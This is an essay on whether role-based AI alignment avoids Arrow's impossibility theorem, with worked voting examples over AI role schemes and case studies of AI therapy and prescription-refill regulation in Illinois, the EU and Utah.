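# Choosing AI Roles, Their Boundaries and Who Settles Them: Does Preference Aggregation Return at a Higher Level?

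## Role-based alignment and the problem it is meant to avoid

Role-based alignment is a proposal about what AI systems should be aligned with. Much work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, treats values as preferences that a system should learn and then satisfy as far as possible. One person's preferences are already hard to learn. When a system serves many people who disagree, someone also has to combine their preferences into one, and social choice theorists, who study this problem mathematically, have shown that no method meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Role-based alignment is meant to avoid this problem. Each AI system would follow the standards of its job, such as tutor, clinician's aide or driver, and the people with a stake in that job would agree on the standards.

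But somebody still has to decide which jobs AI systems may do, and people disagree about that too. So the proposal may remove the difficulty, or may only move it from the behaviour of AI systems to the choice of their roles.

### Combining preferences

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Majority voting between two options is the familiar case and causes little trouble, but problems arise with three or more options.

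Suppose a parent, a student and a teacher have to settle what an AI tutor does when a student asks for the answer to a homework question. The tutor could give only hints (A), give a full worked solution (B) or send the student to the teacher (C). The parent ranks the options A, B, C. The student, who finds hints more annoying than no help, ranks them B, C, A. The teacher ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on the options in pairs, A beats B with the votes of the parent and the teacher, B beats C with those of the parent and the student, and C beats A with those of the student and the teacher. Whichever option they adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

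This is a majority cycle. The same three rankings appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), which credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined. The cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins, but if B faces C first and the winner faces A, A wins.

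In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other procedure could do better than voting on pairs. He did not test procedures one at a time. He wrote down what a reasonable procedure ought to do and asked whether any could do all of it. In their modern form, there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to hold. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations of rankings, and the procedure needs a result for every one.
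- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

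Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Voting on pairs of options fails the second. If any one condition is dropped, some procedures meet the other four, which is why people still argue about how much the theorem matters. Some read it as the end of any talk of a "will of the people", others as a sign that Arrow asked for too much. The procedures he considered also take only rankings as input, because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

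### How the problem entered AI training

AI developers met the problem through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of shaping a language model's behaviour after its initial training. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From a large set of such picks the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. The usual fitting method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

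P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

On that assumption, disagreement between annotators is noise around a judgement they all share. If they want different things, the fitting settles a real dispute without anyone noticing.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback by treating annotators as voters and the model's outputs as candidates. It concludes that any rule for combining feedback that respects unanimity, gives a consistent ranking and ignores irrelevant alternatives must let one annotator decide everything. The argument is short and purely theoretical. It omits the condition of unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to work for every possible combination of annotators' rankings. The conclusion does not follow without that condition, so the paper doesn't show that it holds when annotators' disagreements stay within known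 limits.

Mishra's paper contains an example worth extending. Suppose 100 annotators rank the tutor's options, with the three earlier rankings held in his proportions: 30 rank them A, B, C; 45 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so the cycle remains and the outcome depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | What counts | Result |
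|---|---|---|
| Most first places | Top choices only | B, with 45 |
| Ranked-choice runoff | Top choices, recounted after the weakest option (C) drops out | A, by 55 to 45 |
| Borda | Average share of people who prefer the option to a rival | B (0.60), C (0.475), A (0.425) |
| Copeland | Number of head-to-head wins | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | A random draw that no other draw beats on average | A 50%, B 40%, C 10% |

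(Mishra discusses only the first two rules, and his text swaps their winners.)

The Borda row matters most for practice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem that standard reward learning, given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for each answer, ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does. A developer who used that procedure on these 100 annotators' choices would get a tutor that favours worked solutions and rates hints last, although 55 of the annotators prefer hints to solutions. The Borda rule always yields a ranking by giving up independence. If every annotator moved C to the bottom of their list and left their order of A and B unchanged, A would come out ahead of B.

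Real reward models can do worse than that. They have to generalise to answers nobody has compared, so the score of one answer constrains the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues restate a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees on their order. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common in real data, but every standard voting rule respects it when it occurs, and the training method can fail to.

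*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model fails to represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain a cycle. If there are three or more annotators and their rankings follow a standard statistical model, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where n is the number of possible answers and poly(n) is some positive polynomial. Open-ended text has so many possible answers that this probability is close to 1. But a cycle somewhere among all those answers is a much weaker finding than a cycle among the few best ones, where it would matter most.

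Researchers have mostly responded by building other aggregation rules. Some methods train a model towards the lottery in the table's last row, so that its answers vary and no single option in the cycle wins outright. Others fit several reward models, each to a different segment of the annotators. All of these methods still aggregate preferences, but researchers now choose the rule deliberately.

### The role-based proposal

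Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the target itself. They reject the idea that an AI system with many people to serve should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. That idea has a serious argument behind it, due to John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system as well, obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

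U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Arrow's theorem does not rule out a weighted sum of people's utilities, because the sum uses how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to it on other grounds. People find some options incomparable, and no utility function represents preferences with such gaps. Setting the weights means comparing one person's gains with another's, which requires a moral argument that utility theory cannot supply. Even if the weights were set, nobody could carry out the optimisation, which combines the calculation problem of central planning with the task of inferring what every human being wants. Finally, no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartially benevolent, and any developer who succeeded would hold enormous power.

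Role-based alignment replaces aggregate preferences with role norms, the standards an AI system must meet because it occupies a given role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which on this view means admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, respecting the values behind a request and refusing to harm other people. Its proponents also think that much existing training already works this way under another name. An annotator who picks the more helpful of two answers is judging how well each meets a standard, much as a dog show judge can give the prize to a breed she would never own. The annotator's choice is evidence about the standard and need not reveal what she would like for herself.

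Under role-based alignment, stakeholders negotiate the standards, either for each system as developers build it or in advance for a whole class of systems. The outcome would be many AI systems for many ends, some private, some communal, some universal, each under norms that limit the harm it does to others. Zhi-Xuan had framed the goal this way in 2022, as an alternative to a single powerful system aligned with the preferences of humanity as a whole.

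All this depends on whether people who cannot agree on how to rank outcomes can agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they can, some stronger than others. One is that norms are coarse. A parent and a teacher can disagree about what education is for and still agree that an AI tutor must not humiliate students, and neither has to negotiate over how the developer trains it. Another is that norms can benefit everybody, which gives self-interested parties a motive to agree. Both points seem right, but coarse norms leave detailed disputes for later, such as whether the tutor should give hints or solutions.

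A further reason is that actual agreement may not be necessary, because a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. That saves a great deal of negotiating, but somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to, and people with opposed interests will tend to reach different answers. The most convincing reason covers cases where a system barely affects anyone outside the group that runs it. If two schools cannot agree on an AI tutor's manner, each can run its own tutor, and little is lost. But this avoids conflict by letting people go separate ways, and the paper accepts that disagreement is far more dangerous where AI systems do serious harm to others.

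It concludes that agreement on norms is "likely to be far easier" than agreement on a metric for ranking all consequences. That is plausible, partly because agreement on such a metric would be so hard to reach. But no experiment supports the claim, and agreeing on norms could still be very hard. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote, concedes that securing agreement at scale is slow and takes many resources.

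### What the proposal does not prove

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that role norms require less computation and bargaining, suit a world of self-interested developers, and need no universal scale of value. They do not prove that doing without a global ranking avoids Arrow's theorem. The paper refers readers to the social choice literature for the formal difficulties of aggregation, and it lists social choice among the fields that a full theory of agreement-based alignment will probably have to draw on.

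The tutor example shows why the stronger claim needs its own argument. Options A, B and C were candidate norms for a single role, and the votes of three of its stakeholders still formed a cycle. A defender can reply that stakeholders negotiate as well as vote, so they do not need to produce a complete ranking. Unlike voters with a fixed ballot, they could invent a fourth option, such as hints first and a solution after two honest attempts. But they might also fail to agree, and a process that sometimes ends without a result gives up one of Arrow's conditions, so it does not show that all five can hold together.

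The two literatures describe the same technique in opposite terms. In constitutional AI, developers train a model against a written list of principles, and in the collective version members of the public help to choose the principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this as a step away from preferences and towards norms. Halpern and colleagues write that it inherits the aggregation framing "one level up", because the constitution is the product of aggregating people's preferences over principles. These descriptions are compatible, because the model's target is a set of norms that people with different preferences had to find some way to choose.

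Mishra reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He uses Amartya Sen's theorem on the conflict between private rights and unanimous preference to conclude that no democratic use of RLHF can respect everybody's private preferences at once. He therefore argues that developers should aim for narrow alignment, building a family of models that are each meant for a specific task or group rather than for everyone. This family looks much like a set of roles, except that Mishra divides partly by who the users are, while role-based alignment divides by what the system does. This matters because a group that shares values has fewer conflicting preferences to aggregate, whereas the people involved with a school's AI tutor may have very little in common besides the tutor.

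Mishra also wants developers to disclose how they combine annotators' judgements, and thinks it would be simplest if they all adopted one voting rule. He admits that it is not obvious how they could agree on which. This is a higher-level choice, among procedures rather than outcomes, and he mentions it almost as an aside.

Putting role-based alignment into practice requires answering two questions, which social and institutional roles AI systems should play and which norms should govern them in those roles. The second has had most of the attention. But a school that wanted an AI tutor would need three decisions before anyone could negotiate about hints and solutions. First, it would need to know which roles are permitted at all, such as whether AI systems may mark exams or act as counsellors. Second, it would need role boundaries, which assign tasks and situations to one role rather than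 another, because sooner or later a student will interrupt her chemistry homework to mention that she has not eaten for two days. Third, it would need to know who has jurisdiction, the authority to settle a role's norms, which teachers, parents, students, the education ministry and the company that built the tutor could all reasonably claim. A role scheme is a full set of answers to these three questions, and people can rank rival role schemes as differently as the parent, the student and the teacher ranked A, B and C.

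## Setting out the choice and checking whether Arrow's theorem applies to it

Formally, a role scheme consists of a set of permitted tasks, a grouping of those tasks into roles, and a body with jurisdiction over each role. To keep the counting simple, we assume that no task belongs to two roles and no two bodies share a role. Real schemes break both assumptions, which increases the number of possible schemes.

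### Counting the schemes

Take four tasks in mental health care: screening people for symptoms, writing up a clinician's notes, giving therapy, and offering everyday advice on coping. Three bodies could take charge of a role: a state regulator, the clinicians' licensing board, or the developers together with their users.

Barring all four tasks is one scheme. If a scheme permits one task, there are four tasks to choose from and three bodies to put in charge, which gives 12 schemes. If it permits two, there are six possible pairs. The two tasks can form a single role, with three possible bodies, or two separate roles, with 3 × 3 = 9 possible assignments. Two roles under the same body still count as two, because the body can set different norms for each. Each pair therefore gives 12 schemes, for a total of 72. Schemes that permit three or four tasks can be counted the same way.

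| Tasks permitted | Ways to choose them | Ways to form roles and assign bodies | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 72 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 + 3×9 + 27 = 57 | 228 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 + 7×9 + 6×27 + 81 = 309 | 309 |

The total is 622. For n tasks and b bodies, it is the sum of C(n,k) × S(k,j) × bʲ over all possible values of k, the number of permitted tasks, and j, the number of roles. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n, and S(k,j) is the number of ways to split k tasks into j roles. A fifth task raises the total to 4,117.

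Nobody will rank 622 schemes, so somebody has to draw up a shortlist, and that person can influence the result without voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Many of the 622 role schemes are clones, differing only in who oversees one minor task.

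### Three schemes that form a cycle

Suppose the shortlist has three schemes on it.

- X: AI may act as a therapist. All four tasks form one role, under the state regulator.
- Y: AI may only assist clinicians. Screening and note-writing form one role, under the licensing board, and the other two tasks are off limits.
- Z: AI may offer unlicensed wellness support. Advice on coping is the only permitted task, under developers and users.

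Three groups of equal size have to choose. Patients who cannot get care rank the schemes X, Z, Y, because an assistant for clinicians is no use to someone without a clinician. Clinicians rank them Y, X, Z. They would like to keep therapy for themselves, but if AI is going to talk to their patients, they want a regulator to oversee it. Payers, meaning insurers and public health funds, rank them Z, Y, X, because wellness support costs them nothing, assistants make the staff they already pay for more productive, and AI therapy is a new service they would have to cover.

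Patients and clinicians vote for X over Z, patients and payers vote for Z over Y, and clinicians and payers vote for Y over X. Each result is two to one, and together they form a majority cycle like the one over the tutor's norms, except that these groups are voting on the roles themselves.

The rankings are invented, so the example proves only that a cycle is possible. Three groups that each put three schemes in a strict order can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of those give a cycle. If the groups picked their rankings at random, a cycle would turn up once in 18 tries on average. Real groups don't pick at random, and their shared interests could make cycles rarer or more common than that. More generally, every possible pattern of majority wins and losses arises from some set of individual rankings, a result known as McGarvey's theorem, which Grossi (2021) states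 for an odd number of voters in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. The existence of an example is therefore no evidence about what patients, clinicians and payers actually want. The cycle also concerns only majority voting on pairs, and a theorem is needed to show that other procedures have trouble too.

### Three meanings of "aggregation returns"

Someone who looks at this example and concludes that preference aggregation has come back could mean any of three things.

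- Weak reading: some collective choice among role schemes is necessary.
- Middle reading: people's disagreement over outcomes carries over into disagreement over schemes.
- Strong reading: an impossibility theorem applies to the choice of scheme.

The weak reading is hard to deny, and the point Halpern and colleagues make about AI constitutions goes no further than this. People might try to avoid even this by splitting into groups, each with its own scheme. Conitzer and colleagues consider the same move for AI systems and note that it may not fit existing social structures, because a federal government that wants one system for all its citizens can't adopt two without, in effect, dividing the country. A health service has a similar problem. Somebody would also still have to decide which groups may have their own scheme.

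The middle reading is a claim about people, and evidence could refute it. The strong reading is a claim about procedures, and it depends on which conditions a procedure has to meet. Neither implies the other. People can disagree about schemes in an orderly way that majority voting handles well, and they can also disagree about which scheme is fair, in a pattern that defeats majority voting, when they agree about outcomes. Arrow's theorem is the obvious candidate for the strong reading. (There are others, such as Semih Koray's theorem on rules that have to choose among rules, themselves included.)

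### How Arrow's conditions work together

The proof in Grossi's notes uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for one scheme over another if, whenever all its members prefer the first, the collective ranking places the first above the second, whatever anyone else prefers.

Suppose the rules made clinicians decisive for Y over X because that comparison concerns clinical standards. Add a fourth scheme, W, which keeps AI out of mental health care entirely. Suppose also that clinicians rank the four schemes W, Y, X, Z, while everyone else puts W above Y and X above Z but may order W and Z either way. Y then ranks above X collectively because clinicians are decisive for that pair. Everyone prefers W to Y and X to Z, so weak Pareto puts W above Y and X above Z. The result has to be a ranking, so W must come above Z, even if every patient and payer prefers Z. By independence, the collective ranking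 of W and Z can depend only on how people rank those two. Clinicians are therefore decisive for W over Z as well, and similar steps extend their power to every pair of schemes.

Under Arrow's conditions, someone designing a procedure cannot give a group the final say on one comparison between schemes without also giving it the final say on others.

The rest of the proof shrinks the group. Under the same conditions, for any group, either its members or the people outside it are decisive. If two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both. Taking overlaps repeatedly leaves one person, who is a dictator. The argument for overlaps gives people rankings that would force the collective preference into a cycle, in much the same arrangement as X, Y and Z.

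### Which conditions role schemes have to meet

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options. A single task that could go to any of three bodies already gives four, since the task could also be off limits. One way to avoid the theorem is to vote only on whether a single proposal should replace the arrangement in force. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only procedure that always produces one winner, treats voters alike, treats options alike and never turns a winner into a loser because it gained support. But then whoever makes the proposal has most of the power. If X is in force and a majority prefers Y to X and X to Z, X is replaced if somebody proposes Y but survives if they propose Z.

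Unrestricted domain is easier to question. Arrow wanted a procedure to handle every combination of rankings because people have to choose the procedure before they know what anyone prefers. If they already know something about those preferences, the condition is stronger than necessary. In the best-known case, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along one line and each person has a favourite and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top.

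*Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) points out that the rankings in a three-person cycle are not single-peaked on any line. If rankings are single-peaked on a line of three options, nobody puts the middle one last. Here patients put Y last, clinicians put Z last and payers put X last, so no scheme can be the middle one. A small change would remove the cycle. If payers came to rank the schemes Z, X, Y, nobody would put X last, and X would beat both rivals by two to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites empirical evidence that deliberation sometimes makes people's preferences closer to single-peaked. I would not count on that for role schemes, because they differ in how much AI may do, how the tasks are grouped and who is in charge, and one line can't easily represent all of that.

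Knowing people's motives in advance doesn't rule out voting cycles either. Suppose the three bodies vote among themselves, and each cares only about how many of the four tasks it controls. If the regulator and the licensing board hold two each, the regulator and the developers can outvote the board to give the regulator three and the developers one. The board and the developers can then outvote the regulator to give the board one and the developers three. Finally, the regulator and the board can outvote the developers to restore the original split.

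Unrestricted domain also loses its rationale when people make a choice once, with everyone's preferences already known. Versions of the impossibility exist for that case, but they also require any two comparisons with the same pattern of support to come out the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this condition is easy to reject, because it excludes ethically relevant facts about the options. A legislature might well decide that the majority for Y over X should not prevail, since the people it overrides have no care at all. But it would then have to defend a moral judgement of its own, and it would need a new one when the technology changes and the question comes up again.

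A health ministry usually needs one scheme, plus perhaps a fallback if a court strikes it down, rather than a full ranking. But giving up the ranking doesn't help much by itself. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for procedures that name only a winner or a set of acceptable options. Another approach keeps the ranking but requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this leaves only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the members' unanimous preference always prevails, and each member can veto any collective preference that goes against their own.

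If the oligarchy includes everybody, the rule requires unanimous agreement, which is close to what role-based alignment requires of stakeholders. Under this rule, X, Y and Z all tie, because stakeholders disagree about which option is better in each pair. The status quo then remains by default. If unlicensed wellness apps are already on the market, Z stays, and payers get their first choice by refusing to agree to anything else.

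Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship are harder to give up. A statute that permanently fixed one ranking of schemes would meet every condition except weak Pareto, but it would ignore what everyone wants. An official whose preferences always prevailed would meet every condition except non-dictatorship, but the stakeholders' agreement would not matter. Weak Pareto concerns only unanimity among the people whose rankings count, though, and their unanimity has much less authority if the scheme harms people who had no say.

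That leaves independence, which Conitzer and colleagues identify as the condition to weaken when working with rankings and trying to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. There is a good case for weakening it, because how people rank Z can be relevant to the choice between X and Y when all three are available. The Borda rule uses this information. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, which may be an advantage in a scheme that everyone has to live under.

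In the original example, however, the Borda rule produces a tie, as does any rule that treats the groups alike and the schemes alike, because the example is perfectly symmetrical. Something else has to break the tie, such as a lottery or the size of the groups. Suppose there are 40 patients, 35 clinicians and 25 payers, and the Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second. X wins with 115 points, against 95 for Y and 90 for Z. But X is the payers' last choice, and if they pretend to rank the schemes Y, Z, X, then Y gets 120 points and beats X's 115. Dropping independence therefore lets people gain from misreporting their preferences, and organised groups such as payers are better placed to do this than patients without care.

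People could also supply more than a ranking. For example, they could grade each scheme on a shared scale, and the scheme with the highest median grade would win.

| Scheme | Patients | Clinicians | Payers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Excellent | Good | Poor | Good |
| Y | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Z | Acceptable | Terrible | Good | Acceptable |

These grades fit the original rankings, and X wins. With an odd number of people, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. This depends on "good" meaning roughly the same to everyone. If people's thresholds for awarding a grade can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Patients, clinicians and payers may not share a scale for something as contested as AI therapy.

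So the strong reading, in Arrow's version, holds for a procedure that must handle every combination of rankings, use only rankings, and compare each pair of schemes separately. A designer can reasonably reject the last two requirements, and sometimes the first.

### Preferring a scheme for its results or for itself

The middle reading depends on why people rank schemes as they do. Someone who cares only about results will value a scheme by the outcomes she expects from it:

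V(s) = p(o₁|s)u(o₁) + p(o₂|s)u(o₂) + …

Here p(o|s) is the probability she gives to outcome o under scheme s, and u(o) is how much she values that outcome. If everyone reasons this way and is sure that each scheme leads to a different outcome, they rank the schemes exactly as they rank the outcomes, so any cycle in the group's ranking of outcomes reappears in its ranking of schemes. This is the simplest case of the political scientist William Riker's argument that disagreements over what institutions produce carry over to the institutions themselves.

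Uncertainty can make people rank the schemes differently from the outcomes they are meant to produce. Suppose a patient values AI therapy at 10, wellness support at 6 and a better-equipped clinic at 2. If she is sure that the regulator will approve AI therapists, she ranks the schemes X, Z, Y. If she thinks there is only an even chance of approval, and expects nothing otherwise, X is worth 5 to her and she ranks them Z, X, Y. If all the patients think this way and the other groups' rankings stay the same, Z beats both X and Y in majority votes and the cycle disappears, although nobody's ranking of outcomes has changed. Disagreement over outcomes still produces disagreement over schemes, but majority voting can now settle it.

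People can also prefer a scheme because they think it fair. Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation*, allow for this by having people rank each outcome together with the mechanism that produces it. For example, AI therapists might behave identically under two schemes, one run by the state regulator and the other by the developers. Someone who cares only about results would be indifferent between the two, but someone who thinks companies should not write the rules for their own products would prefer the regulator's scheme.

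Suzumura and Yoshihara's *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* builds a two-stage model on the same idea. Society first chooses a system of rights, made up of rules about what each person may do and what follows from their combined choices. People then act within those rules until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Choosing a role scheme and then letting stakeholders settle the norms is a similar process. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose a system of rights that is liberal and efficient and works whatever people turn out to prefer. Their result counts against any claim that the higher-level choice must fail, although someone would have to check that the conditions hold for role schemes.

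In *Welfarist-consequentialism, similarity of attitudes, and Arrow's general impossibility theorem*, Suzumura and Xu (2004) question Arrow's practice of judging choices only by their consequences for people's welfare. They develop one framework that keeps the focus on consequences and another that drops it, and in each they find some ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

A shared sense of fairness would help in the mental health example. If all three groups agreed that developers must not set the norms for health care products, and put that ahead of results, they would rule out Z, and Y would beat X by two to one. But views about fairness can conflict too. Patients might object to a licensing board on which clinicians regulate their own competition, clinicians to a regulator that answers to politicians, and payers to any body that can impose costs on them without giving them a vote.

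## Deciding which roles AI systems may occupy

A role scheme starts with a list of permitted roles, which a government can draw up in three ways. It can permit every role it has not prohibited, prohibit every role it has not licensed, or permit a role on trial, for a limited time and under supervision.

Permitting AI roles by default suits roles that do little harm, because nobody has to foresee every useful job or wait for a committee to approve it. But a ban usually comes only after a role has done harm. Prohibiting roles by default prevents that harm, but the lost benefits are hard to see, since a patient who never had an AI therapist doesn't know what she missed. A trial produces evidence that a ban cannot, as long as somebody decides beforehand which results would end the trial.

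### How the default can settle the matter

Suppose a legislature needs 60% of its members to change the law, and 55% want to let AI systems work as therapists. The supporters are too few to lift an existing ban, and the 45% who are opposed are too few to impose a new one. The same members with the same views therefore produce opposite results, depending on whether the law already permits AI therapists.

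| Members who want the role permitted | Result if the law now permits it | Result if the law now bars it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Barred | Barred |
| 45% | Permitted | Barred |
| 55% | Permitted | Barred |
| 65% | Permitted | Permitted |

With a 60% threshold, the default applies whenever support is between 40% and 60%. A two-thirds threshold widens that range to between 33% and 67%, and with a simple majority the default applies only in a tie.

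Arrow's theorem does not apply here, because there are only two options. The legislature instead gives up equal treatment of the options, one of the conditions in May's theorem on majority voting. It may have a good reason, such as wanting broader agreement before it admits AI surgeons than before it keeps them out. But the members would have to agree on which roles call for that caution, and each side will favour the default that produces the result it wants. If changing the default also takes 60%, the existing default stays in place.

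That default usually existed before anyone asked whether AI should fill the role, so nobody had to choose it with AI in mind. AI starts out barred from tasks that a licensing law reserves for human professionals, and permitted in roles that never needed a licence, such as friend or life coach.

An official can often start a trial of an AI role without a vote. If making the role permanent then requires 60% of the legislature and 55% already support it, the supporters must win over one opponent in nine. They might do so by showing that the role is safe, or because patients have come to rely on the service and a company would lose customers if it ended.

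### How the list of options can settle it

Suppose 100 people are choosing between two roles for AI in mental health care, and 55 prefer therapist while 45 prefer clinician's aide. Before the vote, someone adds a third option, wellness coach, which draws 20 of the therapist's supporters. If the option with the most votes wins, the aide wins with 45 votes, against 35 for the therapist and 20 for the coach, even though 55 people still prefer therapist to aide.

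A runoff between the top two would restore the therapist's 55 to 45 win. But suppose the aide's supporters think a coach is less dangerous than a therapist, and the remaining therapist supporters think a coach is more useful than an aide. Then the coach beats the therapist by 65 to 35 and the aide by 55 to 45. With the same rankings, the aide wins on first choices, the therapist wins in a runoff and the coach wins head to head. These preferences are single-peaked, with the coach in the middle, and contain no cycle, so the dispute is over which options to list and how to count the votes.

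Keeping the list short also affects which role the group chooses. If nobody had proposed the coach, the group would have adopted a role that 65 of its members liked less than the coach.

### Illinois: a ban with no trial

Illinois allows AI to fill a role close to the clinician's aide, but not the role of therapist. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping therapy notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Clients must agree in writing before a therapist uses AI to help with recorded or transcribed sessions.

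Illinois's Act prohibits AI therapy by default and explicitly extends the ban to AI on the internet. Elected legislators passed it, unanimously according to the trade publisher OPEN MINDS. The Act doesn't record whose advice they took. In OPEN MINDS's *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, the head of the state's licensing department defended the Act by arguing that computer programs generate responses that harm patients.

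Professionals who use AI keep full responsibility for what it produces. Anyone who breaks the law pays the licensing department up to $10,000 per violation. The ban harms people who cannot find or afford a therapist, if AI would have helped them. The extent of that harm may never be known, because the Act sets no review date and does not require anyone to measure it. Utah treated a similar role differently. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*, the state made an agreement with the company ElizaChat over a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

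### The European Union: banned practices instead of banned roles

The EU's AI Act starts from the opposite default. It allows AI systems in any role it does not prohibit, with extra duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 5, as adopted, prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and inferring the emotions of employees or students from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 after a public consultation, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024.

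Most of these bans apply across roles. A school may use an AI tutor, for example, but not one that infers boredom from a student's face. Lawmakers who disagree about whether AI should teach can still agree on that ban, which lends some support to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that coarse norms are easier to settle than a full ranking of outcomes. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the list omits a harmful role, though, that role can keep harming people until lawmakers act.

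### Utah: a trial that a company proposed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* recounts how Doctronic, a health technology company, approached the state with a plan to let AI renew prescriptions. The state therefore started with a single option, written by the applicant. Its reviewers amended the plan, but a list of options drawn up by patients and pharmacists might also have included longer prescriptions or wider renewal powers for pharmacists.

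The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves her identity and photographs her old prescription label. The system checks it against a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start new prescriptions, change existing ones or handle controlled substances.

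The agreement left the state's default ban on AI handling prescriptions in place. The state's licensing division only promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months. That period ended in late October 2026, unless the office granted the one extension that the agreement allows. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene.

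The state consulted medical specialists it chose itself. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the Utah Medical Licensing Board to learn and craft policy, but the board learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In April it asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials pointed out that the board is advisory and that a physician was still approving every renewal. In the second phase, physicians would check renewals soon after the system issued them, and in the third they would check only a random sample.

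Under the agreement, a person injured by a renewal can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state office and the licensing division. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Even so, the health law scholar Michelle Mello thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability for errors. The program also affects physicians outside the company. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the office's director told the board the choice belonged to the patient, so individual physicians could not opt out.

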